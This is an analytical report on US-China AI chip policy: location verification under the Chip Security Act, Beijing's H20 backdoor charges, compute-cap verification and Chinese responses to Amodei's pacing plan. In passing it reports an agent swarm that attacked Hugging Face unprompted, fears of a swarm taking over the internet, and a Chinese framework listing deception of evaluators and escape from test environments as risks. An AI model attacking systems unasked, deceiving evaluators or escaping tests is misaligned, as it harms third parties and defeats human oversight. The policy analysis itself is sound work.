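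The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act by November. Pressure to keep the Act in the bill grew as Congress scrutinised Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, the Southeast Asian chip buyer. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence package. Eastland reports that the three chip bills had changed little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

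Nvidia has started to do part of this itself. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. A year later it said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt the software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. Nvidia has made location tracking a condition of doing business with these customers, although no law yet requires it.

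### The summons over the H20

The Chinese government warned about foreign technology in general before it questioned Nvidia. On 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security, to which CICIR is linked, wrote on its WeChat account that some foreign chips, smart devices and software might contain backdoors that manufacturers had deliberately built in and could use to turn on a camera or microphone, or to collect data. The ministry suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for the most sensitive posts. The translation of the warning in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) doesn't mention the Chip Security Act or delay checks.

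Two days later the White House published an AI plan that called for exploring location verification on advanced chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced chip that the company sold in China. The Trump administration had recently reversed an effective ban on those sales.

The CAC announced that serious security problems had been exposed in Nvidia's chips. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American AI experts' statements that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit evidence.

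The two reasons, a bill that had not passed and what Nvidia was able to build, do not show that an H20 contained a backdoor. The translated announcement includes no test result, description of a faulty component or record of suspicious traffic. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, later also denied that they contained kill switches or spyware, according to *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip "back doors" for China* (Gülen, 2025).

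Legally, a summons is not a penalty, and Geopolitechs calculates that the relevant fines would have been trivial for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse. In 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one that took less than two months, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

The H20 was also an odd target for a complaint about location tracking. Nvidia was selling it to China legally, so finding one in a Chinese data centre would not have exposed a smuggler. Tracking could have shown Washington which user had it. The allegation that the chip could be shut down remotely was more serious, but the Chip Security Act's location requirement does not involve remote shutdown.

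The security complaint coincided with commercial and political ones. Chinese commentators became more sceptical of the H20 because American officials had publicly called it outdated and said that selling it would help limit Huawei's growth in China. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, concluded that the chip was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). Two days later Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had discouraged companies from using it, especially for government and national-security work.

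A government that only wanted to promote Huawei could have made the same accusations. But the advice was stronger for sensitive work, which also fits a worry about foreign hardware, so the two motives are hard to separate.

### What Chinese experts said about tracking

The experts quoted by name were more cautious than the regulator. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of the industry ministry, told the state newspaper *China Daily* that if Nvidia's chips had backdoors, customers worldwide might abandon them for fear of remote shutdowns or data theft. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, said that companies could technically put tracking and positioning functions on chips, but that Nvidia's business would be "dismantled" if it had done so.

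*Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025) reports both interviews. Xiang makes the only technical claim, which is correct. Neither man says he has found a tracker or backdoor in an H20. Both spend more time on commercial consequences, particularly the chance that worried customers would switch to Chinese chips and weaken Nvidia's software advantage. Ma quotes nobody from CICIR, CAICT or a university security laboratory, so the article shows how advisers close to industry defended the summons but gives no independent technical assessment of the chip.

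Later state-media commentary mixed different kinds of tracking. On 13 August Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some server shipments they were investigating. In one 2024 case they hid small trackers in the packaging and even inside Dell servers that contained Nvidia chips, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025). The practice is decades old, with a similar American case in 1985, and is unrelated to a chip that signs a message. But in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, an article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Gong (2025) described the Chip Security Act and then said that such mechanisms had reportedly been found in some American exports. Readers could easily think that Nvidia had already implemented the bill.

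The secret trackers are still the best factual support for Chinese suspicion. American agencies have hidden tracking devices in commercial equipment, sometimes inside the product, but this doesn't show that Nvidia cooperated or that anyone can control its chips remotely.

### Fudan's argument about third countries and remote access

Eight months after the summons, Yao and Li published an essay for CGAIG at Fudan. It is more useful on location verification than most of the commentary because they discuss how the measure would work.

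Some Chinese analysts argue that tracking chips could extend American oversight to institutions with no connection to China. If the March 2026 draft rule had made location verification a condition for small orders, American regulators might have learned where a European or Asian research institute's chips were and whether they were running. A chip in an unapproved place could also have exposed the institute's service providers to legal trouble under General Prohibition 10, which BIS has used against Huawei's Ascend chips.

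The U.S. House draft supports much of this. It would let the Commerce Department verify the ownership and location of any covered chip abroad, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require licence holders to supply the information. It doesn't exempt allied countries. A reply to a delay check also shows that a chip is switched on and connected, but not how heavily it is being used.

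Yao and Li wrongly describe the Act as calling for tracking "at the hardware level". The House draft accepts software, firmware and audits, and expressly doesn't direct Commerce to mandate a hardware method. But their point about oversight doesn't depend on hardware, because an institute that lets an American auditor count its chips every year is also under American supervision.

They also argue that verifying a chip's location can't stop a Chinese customer from renting it remotely. This is correct, and American specialists accept it. Avellar and Grunewald treat where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for as separate problems that need separate checks. Another of the three bills in Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict remote access.

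But the gap isn't a good reason to dismiss location checks. A smuggled chip can serve a military laboratory in China that would never send its data to a foreign cloud. Its owner can also keep using it, whereas a foreign cloud provider can cut off a customer. Closing one route makes evasion harder even if another stays open, and that is worthwhile if the burden on everyone else is reasonable. The burden may seem high to Yao and Li's European institute, which wasn't smuggling chips.

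### The supporters' reply to the backdoor charge

The Center for AI Safety answers the charge mainly by defining a backdoor as a means of hidden access. Software for delay checks would be disclosed, the chip's owner would control it, and it would use existing hardware management channels. It wouldn't read the customer's data or identify the model being trained. It also couldn't disable the chip, which would continue to work normally even after a move to China.

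The group also rejects comparisons with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that put decryption keys in hardware so that law enforcement could read private messages. A delay check reads no messages and needs no new hardware.

This is convincing for the narrow function the group describes, because timing a signed random number doesn't require access to a model or permission to turn off a processor. A published location check isn't a backdoor in the usual sense of the word. Chinese statements that treat tracking and remote shutdown as a single technology are misleading.

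The group also overstates the Act's protections when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Under the clause in the House draft, the Act only doesn't direct Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder or endanger a chip. Commerce therefore can't cite the Act as an order to demand a kill switch, but the clause doesn't prohibit Nvidia from adding one or Congress from asking for one later. Earlier wording directed Commerce to study ways to verify a chip's workload and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The July edits, which are marked in the draft, appear to remove both. A Chinese lawyer who read the May version had some reason to worry about remote control, but less reason after the July edits.

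The group also says that location data would stay with companies unless they had evidence of diversion or tampering. Although the draft doesn't require a live feed to the government, it lets Commerce keep a register of chips and users and demand the information for it. This gives the government access to location data, though it may be reasonable export enforcement.

### A buyer who doesn't trust the designer

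A Chinese data-centre operator can accept everything supporters say about what the software is supposed to do and still refuse the chip, because the operator needs to know what the chip will actually do, including after the next update.

The operator can check some of this by monitoring the network to see when and how often the chip contacts a landmark server, and how much data it sends. The operator can also restrict the connection to that purpose. If Nvidia published the code and gave customers a way to confirm that their chips were running it, outside specialists could look for hidden functions.

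A chip's operator can't inspect billions of transistors, and it can't write its own firmware for a processor that accepts only the designer's. Monitoring network traffic wouldn't reveal a function that stays dormant until the chip receives a particular signal. If the designer controls updates, an update could later add a lock to harmless location software. Chinese commentators raise this possibility, and so does IAPS. It says the mechanisms it proposes would not allow invasive, unilateral monitoring, but it also foresees that regulators could one day disable or slow chips that are in restricted places or whose location they can't verify.

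The owner's ability to switch off the software is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Under the Act, a chip that stops responding would attract suspicion, and a customer that refuses Nvidia's software may not get more chips. The supporters' best reply is that the same distrust applies to an Nvidia chip without location software. Nvidia already designs the circuits and supplies the firmware, so a malicious function could exist with or without the Act, and a delay check adds little to the company's technical power over its customers.

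A location verification requirement would change the legal relationship by obliging Nvidia to use its access to its products on behalf of the US government, against customers whose interests differ from Washington's. Buyers who had trusted the company to resist such requests would have less reason to trust it. Beijing's reasoning is similar to the reasoning the United States applied to the Huawei equipment in the United Arab Emirates.

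The charge is unsupported for the H20, because the CAC produced no public evidence, and it misdescribes a delay check. But distrust of the designer is a sound reason for Chinese ministries to avoid American chips in sensitive work. The Act's supporters can reduce that distrust with published code and independent testing, but a promise in an American statute won't remove it, because Congress can amend the statute.

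### Whether both countries could use location checks

Avellar and Grunewald think location checks developed for export controls could later help monitor international agreements on AI. The Act itself wouldn't make these checks reciprocal, because it covers chips that leave the United States or move within and between foreign countries. Chips that stay in American data centres need no check, so Chinese officials would learn nothing from it about where American developers keep their hardware.

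Neither Yao and Li nor Pan and Xiang discuss a version of location verification that would bind both sides, though Yao and Li's complaint about one-way transparency points towards one. Following the State Security Ministry's advice to replace foreign chips with domestic ones in sensitive work would instead remove that work from any system based on American chips.

One technical advantage of a mutual arrangement is that Chinese inspectors wouldn't have to trust Nvidia's clock or an American map. China could run its own landmark servers in agreed locations and rely on the limit on signal speed, just as American inspectors would. But inspectors would still need to trust that the chip itself had signed the reply. A designer that kept copies of its chips' secret keys could make an ordinary computer answer in place of a missing chip, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei.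 Each country would therefore want to examine how the other's manufacturers created and stored the keys, which is more intrusive than timing a reply.

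## Slowing frontier training and verifying compute limits

Two governments could use location checks to learn where each other's chips are, but to verify a limit on training they would also need evidence of how those chips have been used. Some Western researchers have designed international agreements that would cap training compute and verify compliance through chip inventories, inspections and hardware-based checks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has a looser proposal, in which developers would slow the improvement of their most capable models while Washington keeps its chip controls on China.

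Most of the Chinese replies are to Amodei, who combines limits on American companies with measures against China. A treaty cap would bind American developers as much as Chinese ones. The replies are therefore better evidence of how Chinese institutions view slowing down on American terms than of how they view a cap that both governments negotiate.

### How a treaty could cap training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is among the strictest designs. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.) A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3,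 GLM-5 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

Their design would also put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. That is tiny beside a commercial data centre, but a rough calculation shows why the limit has to be low. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ban:

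10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

A cluster of 1,600 would need only 18 days.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how states that distrust one another could check agreements on AI. For a compute cap, the checks would have three layers:

1. Each country declares its chips, and inspectors compare the declaration with manufacturers' production and sales records.
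2. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips and look for undeclared sites, for example through satellite images and electricity use.
3. Hardware or software on the chips records enough about their work for inspectors to confirm that no training run exceeded the cap.

The first two layers establish only how much training a country could do. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about seven hours and a 10^26 FLOP run in a month, or it could be used all year for inference for customers.

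Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to supply the third layer. The chip's firmware occasionally records a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later. The developer keeps enough information about the training run to account for each snapshot. Inspectors then repeat small parts of the training run and check that the results match. The developer has to explain any snapshot that belongs to no declared run.

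Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer secretly used 5 percent of the chips at a site for a training run, and inspecting any of those chips would reveal the run. A random sample of 90 chips would have about a 1 percent chance (0.95^90) of missing all of them. The same sample size would work even at a very large site, because this probability depends on the share of chips used in the secret run and hardly at all on the total number.

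Sampling is useless for chips that inspectors don't know about, and a low cap makes this problem much worse. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could exceed a cap of 10^24 in three days, but would need more than nine months to exceed 10^26, giving investigators longer to notice the electricity use or hear from an informant. Inspectors therefore need a nearly complete chip inventory to enforce a low cap, but can enforce a higher one despite some mistakes.

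A complete chip inventory would be a large concession for China. Records from Nvidia and TSMC would not cover chips made in Chinese factories, so Beijing would have to let inspectors into Huawei's supply chain and reveal how many Ascend chips China can make. It would also have to account for smuggled chips. American companies would have to let inspectors trusted by Beijing into their most valuable data centres. Because both countries would give up secrets, the arrangement would be closer to reciprocal than anything in the American licensing rules.

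Scher and colleagues would also ban some AI research, because better algorithms would weaken a compute cap over time. A research group can work on algorithms with little equipment, so this ban would be much harder to check than a chip count.

### Amodei's plan and the chip controls attached to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

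His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
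3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe, not that they halt training. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the plan's triggers are checkpoints that activate when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. Amodei's plan is therefore closer to Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines than to a FLOP cap.

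According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, so he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation.

The chip controls in this plan slow China down, which gives American companies more time for safety work. If American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, they can spend up to nine months on that work before they lose the lead. A Chinese reader can believe that Amodei is afraid of losing control of AI and still reject this arrangement, because the extra safety in the United States comes partly from a shortage of chips in China.

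In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third step in November as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He thus does not offer Beijing relief from the chip controls in return for coordination. He outlined American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

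### The foreign ministry

The most authoritative direct reply came from the foreign ministry on 14 September, two days after the first essay. Reuters had asked about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He called for open and inclusive development.

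Poe Zhao reads this as a response to the way Amodei described China, and thinks the ministry took no position on any specific pacing method. That seems right, because in the quoted remarks Guo neither defends maximum speed nor objects to outside evaluators. The title of Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) goes further than those remarks.

Guo returned to the subject the next day, saying that the speed of AI development made it more important to adjust regulation and promptly strengthen safeguards against loss of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should have the main role. His objection is to who makes the rules. Amodei's second step would have companies in democracies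 settle the standards among themselves, which the ministry would hardly accept even if the standards were good.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and a more senior official, published a long essay on AI that weekend. He listed six main risks of AI and said that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he did not mention the calls for a slowdown, and nothing indicates that he or his editors coordinated the timing. But he warned that countries ahead in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards. CICIR is linked to his ministry, so the institute's analysts work close to an official who takes AI risks seriously and sees many of them as coming from the United States.

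### The editorials and the experts

The state newspapers were harsher than the ministry. *China Daily* called the statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. In the passages that CNA quotes, it objected mainly to China's exclusion. It compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said that a safety framework without China "is not quite global".

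This criticism is partly unfair, because Amodei's third step does include China. But China would join after American companies and their allies had agreed on standards and started to apply them. Inviting Chinese developers and officials to help write the standards from the start would answer most of *China Daily*'s objection about membership, though it wouldn't remove the suspicion about motives.

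The *Global Times* editorial, published a day earlier, raised a broader objection. It accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" and said the real aim was to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. An invitation wouldn't resolve this objection if the chip controls stayed. The newspaper also argued that shutting China out of global innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI. It offered little support for this, although developers who never hear about one another's accidents may well repeat them.

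Named experts gave more specific reasons. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies, and the industry analyst Ma Jihua. Xin said American politicians feared that China would catch up faster if the United States slowed down or tightened regulation. He argued that containing China was taking attention away from safety and long-term risks, and that governance should not become a tool for locking in technological advantages. Ma said the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress. Xin's complaint is partly that Washington pays too little attention to safety, and Amodei makes the same complaint.

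Gao Wen comes closest to rejecting a slowdown in itself. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong, he said that development mattered most and that various fears did not justify restrictions that impede it. *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* ("Chinese experts see no need to slow the development of AI") reports his remarks by way of the South China Morning Post and the news agency TASS. But Gao accepts restrictions on systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals. Under that exception, a developer who saw those signs during training might have to stop. He opposes a general slowdown, which would include a fixed FLOP cap, more clearly than he opposes capability checkpoints.

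| Voice | Slowing itself | Exclusion from rule-making | Preserving the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | No position | Objects; wants the UN in the main role | Objects to "vicious competition", without naming chips |
| *China Daily* | Distrusts the motive | Main objection | Objects |
| *Global Times* | Distrusts the motive | Objects | Main objection, including technological barriers |
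| Xin Qiang | Doesn't reject it | Warns of fragmented governance | Main objection |
| Gao Wen | Rejects general limits | Not discussed | Not discussed |

The sources for the table are short statements and quotations that editors selected, so a blank position may only mean that nobody asked about it. But objections to American dominance are much more common than objections to caution. By late November, Global Times had taken a more dismissive tone. Its article *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* mocked Americans for debating whether to "arbitrarily slow AI development" while China advanced steadily.

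Chinese developers also have a practical reason not to slow down first. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories believe they trail American ones by months or more, and that some engineers regard an existential threat as distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that people at American companies may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If she is right, Chinese developers may become more cautious as they catch up and see such behaviour in their own models, which would persuade them more than warnings from a competitor.

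### Liu Chong on when training should slow or stop

Two weeks after the editorials, Liu Chong, who directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at CICIR, published the most detailed Chinese discussion of limits to training. His article appeared just after the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the South China Morning Post covered it on 30 September, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim.

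Liu doubts that governments can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous AI while the technology is changing so quickly. He would rather scale the response to the risk than set what he calls abstract red lines. He also thinks the United States and China should build a shared understanding of new dangers before they attempt comprehensive rules on superintelligence.

As part of the understanding, officials, companies and researchers in both countries would need to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and what criteria determine when rising risk means that a developer should slow or halt training. Proposing such criteria suggests that the proponents do not see every slowdown as an American trick.

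Under a compute cap, inspectors compare the number of operations with a limit that both governments set in advance. Liu's flexible levels fit the technology better than a fixed number, but the two governments first have to agree that the risk has changed, and each will suspect the other of arguing for a halt when it suits its own companies. If an American model showed a new kind of deceptive behaviour, Beijing might see a reason to stop American training, while Washington might see an isolated fault.

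Liu's doubts about a single cutoff don't rule out using a compute threshold only to decide which models need thorough tests, as European law does.

Verification is the larger difficulty. Liu says neither country needs to share core technology or model parameters. Snapshot checks can be compatible with this if inspectors receive only proof that a record matches a declared run. Amodei's evaluators would be more intrusive because they would work inside the company with employee-like access. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed. This would correct an imbalance in public information, but Chinese developers would have less to disclose at first. A lasting agreement would need both sides to report their training.

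Liu wants a minimum of cooperation on risk to continue even if the technological rivalry gets worse. In May 2025, CICIR's research team had described American chip policy as containment, and Liu doesn't withdraw that judgement in his article. He treats chip controls and risk as separate questions, so China can oppose the controls and still agree with the United States on when a training run has become too dangerous.

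CICIR's president, Fu Xiaoqiang, also combined them in November, though with a different emphasis. He wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that technology was developing faster than institutions, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). Amodei starts from much the same observation, but he also wants to slow the technology down while institutions catch up. Fu called for faster legislation, an AI-based national network to detect threats and less dependence on foreign technology. He accused unnamed countries of using technological superiority to contain their rivals.

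### Qiushi's warning and China's existing rules

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned about an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) and said AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. Some also understand the Chinese term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

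The article describes the danger strongly but does not call for slowing down, so it gives no direct support to a training cap or to Amodei's plan. It matters because a Chinese official or scholar can now discuss human extinction without seeming to repeat an American scare story, though anyone who wanted limits would still have to make the case for them.

Chinese companies are working towards the self-improvement that worries Amodei. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". An agreement that covered only American laboratories would not apply to this work.

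China has no legal mechanism that obviously fits a training cap. Its binding rules mainly cover services offered to the public. Regulators can inspect providers' training data and algorithms but, as Poe Zhao points out, no outside evaluator has a right to stay in the laboratory during development. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September, names self-improvement, the deception of evaluators and escape from test environments as risks. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance. Zhou Hui of CASS has proposed giving the State Council the power to suspend dangerous development, and Beijing would need something like that power to enforce a cap.

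Chinese officials have accepted commercial delays before. CNA points out that in 2023 companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules for generative AI. Developers could keep training during that time, though, and postponing a product launch is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a larger model.

### Whether a cap would freeze China's disadvantage

Xin's warning about locking in advantages can apply to any limit that starts while the United States is ahead, though different limits have very different effects. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has more to lose from a freeze than one that has given up.

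Suppose two countries, A and B, each used all their chips on one training run for a year. A could perform 10 × 10^26 FLOP and B could perform 2 × 10^26, so A's largest possible run would be five times the size of B's. (These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of American and Chinese compute.)

| Arrangement | A's largest run (10^26 FLOP) | B's largest run (10^26 FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
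| No limit | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 5 | 5 | 2, with room to reach 5 | 2.5 to 1, falling to 1 to 1 |
| Equal cut of 50 percent | 5 | 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Freeze at current stocks | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 while it lasts |

An equal ceiling removes A's advantage in the largest run. At a ceiling of 5, only A has to change its plans at first, and B can keep buying chips until it catches up. An equal percentage cut preserves the ratio between A and B, even though it sounds fair. A freeze also preserves the ratio and stops B from catching up.

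Whether a freeze hurts B depends on how fast each side's compute would otherwise grow. If B doubled its compute every year and A grew by 50 percent, B would have 8 after two years against A's 22.5, and the ratio would fall to 2.8 to 1. By accepting a freeze, B would give up a real chance to catch up. If the growth rates were reversed, A would have 40 and B 4.5, nearly 9 to 1, and a freeze would keep B from falling further behind. A Chinese analyst who expects domestic chip production to grow quickly should therefore dislike a freeze, while one who expects American controls to keep working might prefer it.

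The charge that a compute cap would lock in America's advantage is right about freezes and percentage cuts but mostly wrong about an equal ceiling. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets an equal ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which would bind both countries' leading developers. Chinese companies might have an advantage under it because they have had to learn to train with limited hardware. If one country's developers needed half as much compute as the other's for the same result, they could build the better model under the ceiling.

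An equal ceiling would still leave A with some advantages. At a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, A could complete ten maximum-sized runs a year and B only two, so A could try more ideas and serve more customers. A could also keep the larger models it had trained before the agreement, unless the treaty restricted those too. If the agreement collapsed, A could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in six months, while B would need two and a half years. China would therefore have good reason to ask for limits on chip stocks or old models as well as on new training runs.

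Amodei's plan does not set an equal ceiling. If A held its largest run at 10 for two years while B doubled its compute annually, B would go from 2 to 8 and nearly close the gap. A slowdown by American companies would by itself help China compete, which is why Amodei pairs it with chip controls. If the controls held B's growth to 20 percent a year, B would reach only 2.9. The Chinese objection to a locked-in disadvantage is strong against this combination, but it applies specifically to the chip controls.

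## The cooperation Chinese experts propose and the conditions they set

In the arguments over chip rules and slowdowns, Chinese experts mostly explain what they reject. Scholars at CISS, CICIR and Fudan published suggestions for cooperation in May 2026, the week President Trump visited Beijing. During the visit, he and President Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments, which had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024.

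### The agendas of May 2026

Concordia AI's newsletter summarised these suggestions in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and asked for narrow work on risks that both countries clearly share. She worries that AI will give non-state groups new means of attack, for example in cyberspace or biology, and that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She suggested four activities:

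- technical exchanges on evaluating the safety of AI;
- exercises, joint or parallel, that rehearse AI-related emergencies;
- talks on terminology and risk frameworks;
- a way to communicate about AI incidents.

Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao proposed building on the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. He would extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, bring it into the United Nations, and add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thinks that a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, and that the two countries therefore need to agree on red lines for its use in those systems. His list of civilian issues for cooperation includes loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse, deepfakes, employment, climate change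 and public health.

CICIR published a broader and less practical essay about how China and the United States could coexist. The essay describes AI as one area that needs "constructive strategic stability", the phrase Beijing uses for the relationship it wants with Washington. It warns that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and cites Anthropic's Mythos model to show how fast capabilities are advancing. It argues that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries towards effective governance.

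### Why compute is missing

None of these proposals, as the newsletter summarises them, concerns compute. They don't include exchanging reports on large training runs, common rules for cloud providers, location checks or a cap on compute. Cai Cuihong of Fudan, who also published an essay that week, mentions cloud services only to warn against treating them as a security problem.

A short summary can omit minor items, so the absence of compute doesn't show that the experts reject compute governance. Some of the proposals could include it. Participants in talks on risk frameworks could compare Western compute thresholds with Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines, and experts exchanging evaluation methods could use a compute threshold to choose which models to test.

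Sun's omission was probably deliberate. He told the news agency AFP that leaving the export of advanced American chips to separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" for the AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reported that in September he classed chips, computing power, models and export controls as areas of competition, and AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents as shared risks.

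Sun used to be more critical of keeping the subjects apart. In *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (2024), he and his CISS colleague Zhang Xueyu called it contradictory for Washington to hold an AI dialogue while suppressing Chinese technology. They said the suppression had greatly reduced China's willingness to reach agreements on AI. But they also complained that official talks tended to stall over restrictions and sanctions. Separate meetings would address the stalling, and Sun can recommend them while objecting just as strongly to the chip controls.

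China Economic Net's October commentary on the new dialogue, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), follows the same pattern. It proposes talks on the limits of AI applications, controllability, malicious use and emergencies. It refers to chips only indirectly, in a complaint that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation.

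Separating the subjects may keep the safety talks going, but it creates a problem for compute governance. A training cap uses chips to reduce a shared danger, so it belongs to both of Sun's strands. If governments leave all chip issues to trade negotiators, the officials who discuss loss of control will never consider a cap, and the negotiators will have little reason to.

### Cai Cuihong's three principles

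Cai is deputy director of CGAIG at Fudan, and her essay is the most explicit about conditions. She observes that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become unless they adopt shared guardrails. She sets three principles for cooperation:

1. **Reciprocity.** The two countries should exchange incident reports, methods for evaluating and red-teaming models, and ways to detect deepfakes and trace where content came from. China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessments, technology reviews or compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone.
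2. **Bounded scope.** Cooperation should deal with high-risk problems: cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems, threats to critical infrastructure and the use of AI in nuclear command. It should include incident reports, crisis communication and early warning. AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers as security matters.
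3. **Openness.** A few technological powers should not run global AI governance as a closed club. The Global South must have a part in it.

Cai's first principle requires more than equal duties. A rule could bind American and Chinese developers equally and still violate it if Washington had written the rule alone. Her third principle is also in some tension with CICIR's essay. If only China and the United States can lead the world to a framework, they will probably settle its main points before anyone else joins. *China Daily* later criticized Amodei's plan for much the same thing.

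### The principles applied to three compute measures

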